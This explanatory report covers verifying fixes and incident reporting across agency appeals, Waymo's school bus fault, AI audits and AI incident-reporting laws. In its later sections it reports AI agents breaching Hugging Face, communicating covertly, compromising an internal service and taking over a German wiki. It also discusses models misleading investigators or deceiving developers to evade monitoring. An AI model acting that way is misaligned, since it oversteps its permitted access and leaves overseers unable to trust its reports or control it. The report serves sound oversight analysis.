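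Agencies also need to check appeals for problems that could affect other cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four Australian agencies that together accounted for 96% of new tribunal cases between July 2023 and May 2024. Only Comcare, which runs a workers' compensation scheme, consistently tracked and reported a full set of basic measures, including how often the tribunal overturned its decisions. Services Australia now has a team that checks each ruling for wider implications, and it can search outcomes by keyword. Twice a year, the refugee division of the Department of Home Affairs analyses why the tribunal has sent decisions back.

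None of the four agencies paid much attention to the cases they settled, although about three-quarters of Comcare's cases and up to 81% of welfare cases that go to a second review end in settlement. Some people settle because they finally get a proper explanation, and others because the agency realises it was wrong. An agency can't tell which happened unless it records the reason.

The Ombudsman recommended that agencies report overturn rates, settlement rates and common themes to senior executives every quarter, and share the results with the staff who make the original decisions. This is sensible, but the investigation looked at procedures and didn't test whether agencies with better reports made fewer errors. Comcare credits its strategy with cutting its open tribunal cases from 805 to 397 in three and a half years, but quicker settlements could produce that fall even if the original decisions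 didn't improve. The Ombudsman also warns that staff may manipulate a measure once it becomes a target. For instance, an agency could lower its overturn rate by settling every case it expects to lose.

### A month of appeals

Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 10,000 decisions a month. People appeal against 100 of them, and reviewers reverse 30. The agency records the main issue in each appeal.

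| Issue | Appeals | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that arrived late | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| Number of people in the household | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Income averaged over the year | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Other | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 30% |

A manager who sees only the total may think that 30% is normal. Counting reversals by issue helps only a little, because late documents and averaged income each have 12. The last column shows that most people who appeal over late documents lose, while the agency is nearly always wrong when people appeal over averaged income. The people who win over late documents bring evidence that the software never had.

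The agency could set a threshold in advance. If reviewers reverse at least five decisions on one issue in a month, and those reversals make up more than half of the appeals on that issue, the system's owner would have to review the rule within ten working days and record the outcome. In this example, only averaged income meets the threshold. The threshold would rarely trigger an unnecessary review, since an issue with 15 appeals and a usual reversal rate of 20% would cross it by chance in fewer than one month in 200.

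The owner then finds that the software averaged income in 1,500 decisions that month, so 1,485 people did not appeal. The 80% rate probably overstates the errors in their decisions, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. Instead of assuming another 1,188 errors, the owner has staff check a random 100 of the 1,485 decisions, and they find 40 errors. This implies about 594 errors in the whole group, with a plausible range of roughly 450 to 740.

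Appeals have therefore corrected 12 of about 606 errors, or 2%. Doubling the number of appeals the agency can handle might raise that to 4%. If the agency stopped averaging, it would prevent about 600 errors a month, and it could reopen the old cases without waiting for people to complain.

Settlements can hide a recurring error. If the agency settles 11 of the 15 appeals about averaged income and reviewers reverse three of the other four, a count of formal rulings falls short of the threshold, even though the software hasn't changed. The agency should also count every settlement in which it gave way.

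Tribunal rulings also arrive late. Half of Services Australia's cases took more than 16 weeks, during which the software in this example would make over 2,200 more errors. Staff overrides and internal reviews usually come sooner, so the agency should count those under the same codes.

The Robodebt rulings would probably have crossed such a threshold. The Royal Commission's 431 adverse cases come to around ten a month over three or four years, and the departments lost far more cases about income averaging than they won. But the review would have gone to those same departments, which already had legal advice against averaging and had chosen not to appeal. The counts and the owner's written answer should therefore also go automatically to someone outside the organisation, such as an auditor, who can ask why the rule is still in use.

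## Checking that the repair worked

The Therac-25's manufacturer changed its machines after the Hamilton overdose without having reproduced the fault, so it couldn't test whether the change had fixed it, and four more overdoses followed.

Engineers usually test a repair against their own idea of the cause. If that idea is wrong, the repair and the test will both miss the real fault. They may also want the report closed so they can move on to other work. A report should therefore stay open until someone else has confirmed, with the system in normal use, that the error has stopped. This could be a tester from another team or a safety officer. The person who reported the fault is often a good choice, since they know what it looks like, and hearing the result gives them a reason to report faults in future.

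### Setting up a check

Suppose a hospital's AI tool misses 15% of bleeds on scans from a new make of scanner and 5% on scans from the others, and the vendor sends an update. The safety officer might check it like this:

1. Write down the expected change before installing the update. Here, misses on the new scanner should fall to 5%.
2. Measure the miss rate in the same way before and after, on the new scanner and on the others, using the radiologists' own readings as the correct answers.
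3. Look for new errors. A vendor can reduce misses by making the tool flag more scans, but if it flags too many healthy patients, those with real bleeds wait longer.
4. Decide in advance what result will reopen the report, and who will watch for it.

The officer needs enough cases to tell a good repair from a useless one. In the first 20 bleeds on the new scanner, the tool would miss an average of three if the update did nothing and one if it worked. Luck could easily hide that difference. In 100 bleeds, the averages would be 15 and 5. If the officer reopens the report at ten or more misses, the chance of reopening it when the update worked is about 3%, and the chance of closing it when the update did nothing is about 6%.

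Measuring the other scanners guards against a different mistake, which is crediting the update with an improvement that would have happened anyway. People tend to report a fault after an unusually bad month, and the next month is likely to be better regardless. If misses fall just as much on scanners that never had the fault, the update probably isn't the reason.

A later change to another part of the system can also undo a confirmed repair. Engineers can reduce this risk by rerunning the original failing cases on every new version.

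### Robotaxis and school buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on the side of the bus, is extended. Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in Austin. Starting in August 2025, the city's school district recorded Waymo cars passing stopped buses, and it kept recording new cases after the company said it had fixed the problem.

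| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | The school year began. |
| Mid-September | Waymo widely deployed a software release that turned out to have a fault. |
| 17 October | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened an investigation. |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installed a fix. |
| 20 November | The district reported 19 passes and told Waymo to stop driving at school bus times. Waymo refused. |
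| 1 December | The district's citations had reached 20. |
| 10 December | Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. |
| Mid-January 2026 | The district's count reached 24. |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opened its own investigation. |
| 25 March | Another Waymo car passed a bus. |
| 6 November | NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had been adequate. |

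Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to the new release, which changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. Engineers found this in October while investigating a rise in cars passing stopped school buses. They wrote and validated a fix, then installed it in stages.

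On 5 November, the first day of the installation, Waymo assured the district that updates were in place to resolve the issue. Austin ISD replied in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five passes had happened since 5 November. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were not working.

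That evidence was weaker than it looked, because the cars in the five recent passes may not have had the fix yet. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the 19 passes to between 19 August and 14 November, so all five recent ones happened during the installation. But Waymo had encouraged the misunderstanding by describing the repair as in place when most of the installation was still to come.

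The next citation was harder to dismiss. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* quotes a district spokesperson as saying Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December, two weeks after it finished the installation. By mid-January the count was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

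### A repaired fault and a continuing problem

Before the fix, the district recorded about 1.5 passes a week. Between mid-November and mid-January, about six school weeks excluding holidays, it recorded five. At the old rate, it would have recorded about nine. Even if nothing had changed, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing five or fewer, so these figures suggest an improvement but don't establish one.

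In the recall report, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the district's first 19 passes had another cause, or one that Waymo hadn't identified. At the same pace, those other causes would have produced three or four passes in the next six weeks of school. There were five, which is consistent with a repair that completely removed the fault Waymo had found but didn't address the other causes.

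NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains one of the later passes. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The November fix changed how the software weighed blocking a bus against staying put, so it could not have prevented this pass.

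Waymo could have confirmed that its cars no longer made the original mistake and still been wrong to tell the school district that the problem was over. A check should therefore specify the expected change in both the fault that engineers think is responsible and the harm people want to stop, which here is cars passing stopped buses.

Later figures are more encouraging. The district had issued 25 tickets by early March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), only one more than by mid-January. At the autumn rate there would have been about ten more. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports the further pass on 25 March. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. However, the company had also gathered data on the district's buses in December and says it improves its software continuously, so the decline doesn't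 show that the November fix was enough.

### What the district's cameras added

The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers, so it already had a way to detect violations before Waymo's software went wrong. The bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. Staff reviewed the video only after hearing that a Waymo car had passed a bus in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

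That Atlanta case also prompted NHTSA to open its first investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The file listed one incident, from a news report. NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been others, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Within five weeks, the district could supply 19 incidents, each on video.

The cameras recorded every pass, whatever the cause, so they could catch both a software fault and a remote worker's mistake. Their owner also gained nothing from declaring the repair a success. Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first pass that the company later linked to the fault, but without the cameras, outsiders would have had to rely on Waymo's account of whether the fix had worked.

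The cameras could not show why a car had moved, so investigators needed the exchange between the car and the remote worker. The district also had no record of how often Waymo cars stopped correctly, so it could count passes but not calculate a failure rate.

Waymo responded with different measurements. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports a statement from its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said that Waymo's cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, that none of the passes had led to a collision, and that the company was confident its cars did better than human drivers around school buses. He may be right, as human drivers pass Austin's buses a little over 7,000 times a year, and six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus on 12 January. But a fair comparison would use the number of passes per encounter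 for both groups. Even if Waymo's cars do better than human drivers, they could still have a fault that the company has failed to repair.

In early December, the district offered its buses and a parking lot for a joint session. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses of different makes for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. A parking lot is a good place to learn how lights and stop arms look to a car's sensors, but a test there leaves out traffic and would be unlikely to reveal that a remote worker misjudges a picture.

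### Who could reopen the case

The district had evidence that the problem continued but little power to act on it. Texas has barred cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017. The school district's police could issue tickets, and Waymo paid each one on time while its cars kept passing buses. Travis Pickford, the force's assistant chief, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A fine reaches a human driver directly, but it can change how a driverless car behaves only if someone passes the information from the people who pay the tickets to the engineers.

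NHTSA had the power to press for a new repair. On 24 November, the head of its defects office asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at bus times, whether it had developed an appropriate fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). These were reasonable first questions, but they did not cover whether the passes had stopped, so Waymo could have truthfully answered that it had installed a fix without saying whether it worked. NHTSA sent a much longer request for information on 3 December.

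The recall's completion rate could not show whether the repair worked either. Car makers normally track a recall by how many vehicles have received the repair. Waymo owns its whole fleet and updates it remotely, so it had reached 100% before it filed the paperwork. That figure would have been the same if the repair had done nothing.

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix, NHTSA opened a recall query to review it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A recall query can lead to a demand for another recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents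 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

Most incidents came after the fix, but how strongly that counts against the repair depends partly on the length of each period. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the three months before the fix and 60 in the 11 months after it. Most would have come afterwards, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by about 60%. People were also looking harder after the fix, which tends to raise the count. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so only the agency and Waymo can calculate the actual rates. Even a lower rate would not make the repair adequate if cars were still passing buses for reasons that Waymo could have found and fixed.

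The NTSB's investigation may explain more of the individual passes. The board expected it to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, and its preliminary report does not give a probable cause.

### Naming companies in public

Outside measurement can also push companies to make repairs in the first place. The best-known attempt to test this is *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which followed up a 2018 audit of face analysis software called *Gender Shades*. The 2018 audit found that software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ often got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong. *Actionable Auditing* tested the three companies' products again, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

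All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The companies not named in the first audit did much worse than the named ones, as Raji and Buolamwini report:

| Company | Error rate overall | Error rate for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

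Publicity is a plausible explanation, since the named companies had an obvious reason to act and did so quickly. But the study measured Amazon and Kairos only once. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% a year earlier, it would have fallen by almost 19 points without anyone naming the company, more than the smallest drop among the named companies. The three named companies also weren't chosen at random, and they may have had more staff working on the problem or updates already under way.

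Amazon's response strengthens the case a little, since it released an updated product after *Actionable Auditing* named it. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest gaps between groups on gender classification, the task for which auditors had publicly criticised them. Large gaps remained on other tasks. This fits the idea that companies repair what outsiders measure, but it also means that repeating the same test can make the whole product look better than it is. Auditors checking a repair should run some new tests as well as the old ones.

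These products are now many versions out of date, so the error rates don't describe today's software, but the problem with the study's design is still relevant. To separate the effect of publicity from general progress, researchers would need to measure every company before the announcement, name some of them at random, and then measure them all again. Few auditors would withhold a serious finding from the public for that purpose. It would be more practical to measure all the companies several times beforehand and compare any change after publication with the existing trend.

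### Duties to answer

Some public bodies, such as the NTSB, can't order anyone to remove a hazard they find, but the law requires the recipient of their warning to reply. When the NTSB addresses a safety recommendation to the US transport department, which includes NHTSA, the department must say in writing within 90 days whether it will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for a refusal. Private companies such as Waymo can also receive recommendations, but they don't have this duty to reply.

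In England and Wales, a coroner who investigates a death and sees a risk of further deaths must report it to a person or organisation with the power to act. The recipient has 56 days to reply, unless the coroner allows longer. The reply must set out what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing. The coroner can't compel the recipient to carry out the plan.

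Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, write that transport companies typically adopt the NTSB's recommendations, and the board has long put the share at around 80%. The board's follow-up is closer to a real check than a reply deadline is, because the board can accept a promising answer and still keep the recommendation open until it is satisfied with the action taken. But adoption shows only that the recipient did what the board asked or something equivalent, not whether accidents then became rarer.

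Coroners have no comparable routine for checking whether promised changes are made and work. A hospital could fully meet its legal duty by replying on day 50 that it will retrain its staff. If the training never happens, the coroner may find out only after another death.

Suppose a regulator sends 100 warnings. Ninety recipients reply on time, 70 of them promise to act, 50 keep the promise, and in 35 cases the hazard goes away. The regulator can report a 90% reply rate, although nearly two-thirds of the hazards remain. Someone has to go back and check the hazards to discover this. A deadline for replies is still valuable, because a named organisation has to commit in writing to something that others can check later. It could be more useful if the regulator also required a second reply, perhaps after six months, with measurements from before and after the change.

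### Promises made after an incident

Software companies face the same problem with their own staff. After a serious failure, a team usually writes a review, often called a postmortem, that ends with a list of actions to prevent a repeat. Google advises giving each action an owner and a priority, and entering it in the system engineers use for their ordinary work. Otherwise it may remain in a document nobody opens again. Atlassian, which makes software for managing this kind of work, sets its teams a target of four or eight weeks, depending on the service, to complete the most important actions.

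Few companies publish how many of these actions they finish, so there is no good general figure for how often they lapse. Everyone agrees that the work matters in the weeks after an outage, but two months later it may be competing with new features that customers have asked for, and the engineer who promised to do it may have changed teams.

A high completion rate can hide a failure to make the repairs that would prevent the next incident. Say a company has four incidents a month and each review produces five actions. If its engineers complete 16 of the 20, the completion rate is 80%, but the backlog still grows by 48 actions a year. The unfinished actions are probably the hardest ones, because adding a warning to a manual takes an afternoon, while redesigning the part that failed may take three months.

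Managers would learn more by asking, after each new incident, whether an earlier review had recommended an action that would have prevented it. If that action was still open, the company has a problem with follow-through. If someone had marked it as done, the repair didn't work or a later change undid it. To tell these cases apart, the tracking system needs separate entries for the day an engineer released the change and the day somebody else confirmed that it worked. Many trackers have only one box, which engineers tick when they finish writing the code.

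## Reporting to providers, regulators and the public

A company that repairs a fault in its own system has little reason to tell anyone else about it, even though other companies may have the same fault. Laws in the EU, California and New York require some reports to outsiders, and a few AI companies have begun to publish their own.

### From an overseer to the authorities

The EU's AI Act sets out a full reporting chain for high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to judge job applicants. In the earlier hiring case, poor audio caused transcription errors that lowered some applicants' scores, especially when English was not their first language. Under the Act, information about this fault would travel like this:

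1. Article 14 requires the provider to design the software so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the employer to give that job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
2. The employer monitors the software and informs the provider "where relevant". If it has reason to think that the software puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must stop using the software and tell both the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules.
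3. Under Article 72, the provider collects and analyses data on how the software performs throughout its life, including data from employers.
4. Under Article 73, the provider reports any serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened.
5. The provider investigates and corrects the fault. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and it can order the provider to correct the software or take it off the market.

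A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident as soon as it finds a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died, or two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or broke the law in a way that affects people across several EU countries.

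A provider can send an incomplete first report and add to it later. The Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has options for initial, follow-up and final reports. It also has separate fields for the dates when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised it had to report it. An authority could use these dates to see how long each step took. If OpenAI had filled in such a form about the Medicare portal, the dates would have shown the gap of up to 54 days before anyone documented the access.

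The chain is weakest at the second step, where an employer decides what is relevant enough to pass on. A hiring manager who ignores one doubtful score may not think it relevant. Unfair scoring could count as a breach of fundamental rights, but a single low score proves nothing, and the breach becomes visible only when somebody compares hundreds of applicants. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for a similar reason. They argue that it assumes one system causes one event, and so could miss harm that builds up over many events or comes from several systems reacting to each other. German fuel prices, for instance, rose when sellers' pricing algorithms responded to one another without explicit coordination.

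They also object that the draft gives users, researchers and civil society groups no structured way to report. A rejected applicant who suspects the software would have to persuade the employer or the provider to start the process. A provider that corrects a system that breaks the Act's requirements must inform the organisations that use it, but the employer doesn't have to tell the manager who first noticed the problem.

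### What applies in December 2026

Most of this chain is not yet in force. The EU had planned to apply the rules for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but postponed them a few days before that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. The earlier date applies to the hiring software, and the later one to the head CT tool, which is a medical device.

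Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone. However, they cover only high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone Article 6, which defines those systems. Providers therefore probably won't have to file any Article 73 reports before December 2027. The CT tool's maker already has to report serious incidents under the EU's medical device rules, and even after 2028 the AI Act will add only reports about fundamental rights.

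The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also relaxes a training rule that already applied. Organisations that supply or use AI must now take measures to support their staff's learning about it, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. This could also reduce the number of reports, because overseers who don't understand a system are less likely to notice its faults.

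Many older systems may stay outside the rules for longer. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act will apply to systems already in service before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, and that the position of public authorities is unclear. This could discourage providers from making large repairs. If redesigning an old hiring tool to fix a fault counts as a significant change, the company takes on all the duties for high-risk systems, while a competitor that leaves a similar fault alone does not.

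### General-purpose models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks) are already in force. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful ones to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google does.

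Under the code, a company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the cause and the company's response. The Commission has published a form for them, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

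The regular updates prevent a company from filing one notice and then going silent. But the company decides when an incident is resolved, and the code doesn't require anyone else to confirm that the repair worked.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, whose internal reporting channel for staff appeared earlier, also requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

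- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" refers to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
- a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out such behaviour

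*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois will use essentially the same definition but a shorter deadline when they take effect at the start of 2027. New York's law also creates an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Can the recipient require a repair? |
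|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Yes |
| AI Act and code of practice, most powerful general-purpose models (now) | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | EU AI Office | Yes, through the Commission |
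| California, SB 53 (now) | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | DIGIT | Not through the reporting rule |

California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A company therefore risks a fine if it hides an incident, but it can comply with the reporting rule without changing anything after it reports one. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, which the EU's draft guidance does not provide for.

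All of these reports go to public authorities. No deadline in the table covers telling the organisation whose computers a model has entered, although other laws may require that, for example when someone has accessed personal data. OpenAI had documented the access to the Medicare portal by 12 August. If the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, the AI Office in Brussels would have heard by 17 August, but Services Australia could still have heard nothing until 10 September.

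### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face breach

California officials said that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Many people had expected these laws to cover this kind of event. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out two of the four kinds of incident, and the damage was far from catastrophic, which rules out a third. The fourth kind comes closest, because the agents had been communicating covertly, but someone would have to judge whether this amounted to deceiving OpenAI and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

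New York's shorter deadline would make no difference to an event like this. Suppose developers have 50 serious incidents in a year, two of which meet the definition. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to three would get those two reports to the state 12 days sooner, but the state would still hear nothing about the other 48. Fischer and Presta write that no known case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met the definition.

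OpenAI notified the EU, but it may not have had to. The breach involved no death, damage to critical infrastructure or other harm that clearly meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. Under the Commission's guidance, cybersecurity breaches count, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance is not binding. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that the Act required the report. A company could also argue that it is covered by the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market.

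The EU's rules nevertheless had more effect than California's. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, so it at least had enough information to ask for more. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Other AI companies could learn from this breach mainly because OpenAI chose to publish a report and let two outside organisations examine part of what happened.

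None of these rules would have required OpenAI to report the warning signs, either. By 6 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had compromised one of its internal services, but nobody outside the company had been harmed. If the law had required a report of this near miss within 72 hours, OpenAI would have had to file it by 9 July, two days before the breach of Hugging Face began. A regulator could have done little in two days, but preparing the report might still have helped. An employee who had to list related events might have asked other teams and learned of the covert communication that one of them had seen in May.

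### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published its brief on 18 September 2026. It recommends that governments:

1. require companies to report near misses as well as incidents
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent's actions to whoever runs it
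5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they make the changes, and ensure that the whole industry hears the lessons

Better tracing could have saved the three or four days between Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to one week in July, but an investigator with legal powers could have examined the decisions in May and June.

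Data preservation matters most for faults that take a long time to notice. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep those systems' logs for at least six months. If an employer first suspects unfair scoring after nine months and has kept logs only for the minimum period, the logs from the first three months are gone, and nobody can work out which applicants the software wrongly rejected in that time.

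The seventh recommendation would do the most to get reported problems fixed, and it would cost less than the others. A regulator that receives 20 serious reports a year can follow up all of them, whereas near-miss reporting could bring in thousands. But nobody has yet tried the measures proposed in GovAI's brief together on AI companies.

Independent investigations could also be harder than expected. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. Investigators should therefore rely more on logs and other records of what a model did than on the model's own explanation.

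New York's law covers models that took a lot of money and computing power to train, but Matias and Zhang also point out that a small company can build a risky agent from a freely available model, and the model's developer may never see what the agent does. GovAI's list would only partly solve this problem. Matias and Zhang recommend judging risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate, and collecting reports from every organisation in the supply chain.

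### The case against wider reporting

Regulators could receive more reports than they can use. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face breach covered billions of runs. If one run in a million counted as a near miss, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. An agency with five analysts, each spending two working days on a report, could handle about 550 a year. Staff might then miss an urgent report among hundreds of trivial ones, much as hospital staff can stop noticing alerts when there are too many.

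NASA's analysts handle a large volume of aviation reports by sorting them quickly and studying only some in depth. An AI regulator could do the same, and could let companies combine similar near misses in one report. It would have to pay for enough analysts, because without them a wider duty to report could do more harm than good.

Companies may also have to report the same event under several laws, which the EU has tried to limit. According to A&O Shearman, banks and other financial firms already report major computer incidents under a separate law, so the draft guidance asks them for an additional AI Act report only if the incident involves fundamental rights, as when loan decisions are discriminatory.

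Legal exposure is a more difficult problem. A frank account of what went wrong could help someone sue the company or a regulator fine it, so lawyers may advise staff to write as little as possible. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. In Europe, OpenAI sent a report that the law may not have required and then faced an investigation, which could also discourage other companies from reporting. But the breach was already public, so OpenAI might have faced the investigation anyway.

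The legal protection that GovAI wants to try out would address this, but a company shouldn't be able to escape all consequences by reporting. The FAA's waiver for pilots is a good model because it lifts the penalty but not the finding that someone broke a rule. A waiver for AI companies could reduce fines for those that report promptly, while still letting regulators order repairs and victims sue.

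Detailed reports can also help attackers. Anyone who obtains a report of an unfixed flaw can exploit it, and an agency that stores hundreds of such reports is an attractive target. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, partly for this reason. A company can reduce the risk further by sending technical details only to those who need them for the repair, and by publishing a short account at first and a full one once the flaw is fixed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) likewise stresses getting timely, usable information to the right people, though the Forum is an industry body whose members have an interest in who those people are.

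These objections apply mainly to sending everyone every detail of every event. They are much weaker against a short confidential notice of a serious near miss, because the notice takes an hour to write and needn't explain how to repeat the incident.

### OpenAI's rules for publishing cases

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced its own rules for publishing cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The company wants to track, investigate and disclose such cases systematically, according to its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI had previously published them irregularly, often waiting until it had several to report together.

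Any employee can flag a case and ask the company to publish it. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes the people who decide as senior safety and alignment leaders. They place each case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out:

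| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex, and may involve notifying outsiders or a broader safety review | None |

A published report describes what happened, any harm it caused and how the company found out. OpenAI says it will publish even when it can't yet fully explain the behaviour. The new target for a case that needs a minor investigation is less than three weeks, which is a considerable improvement. One of the six cases OpenAI published on the first day dated from October 2025, about 11 months earlier.

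The most serious cases are likely to take the longest to publish. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track, according to a Reuters report published by CNA. Under the present rules, OpenAI could meet all its targets and still leave its worst incident unpublished for a year. Complex cases take longer to investigate, but OpenAI could still set a deadline for a first notice.

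Critics can also object that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a dormant German wiki, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. After Reuters revealed this in September, OpenAI said that the takeover wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Both statements may be true, but outsiders could judge them only after a journalist had found the case. According to CNA, OpenAI has admitted some other incidents only after third parties made them public.

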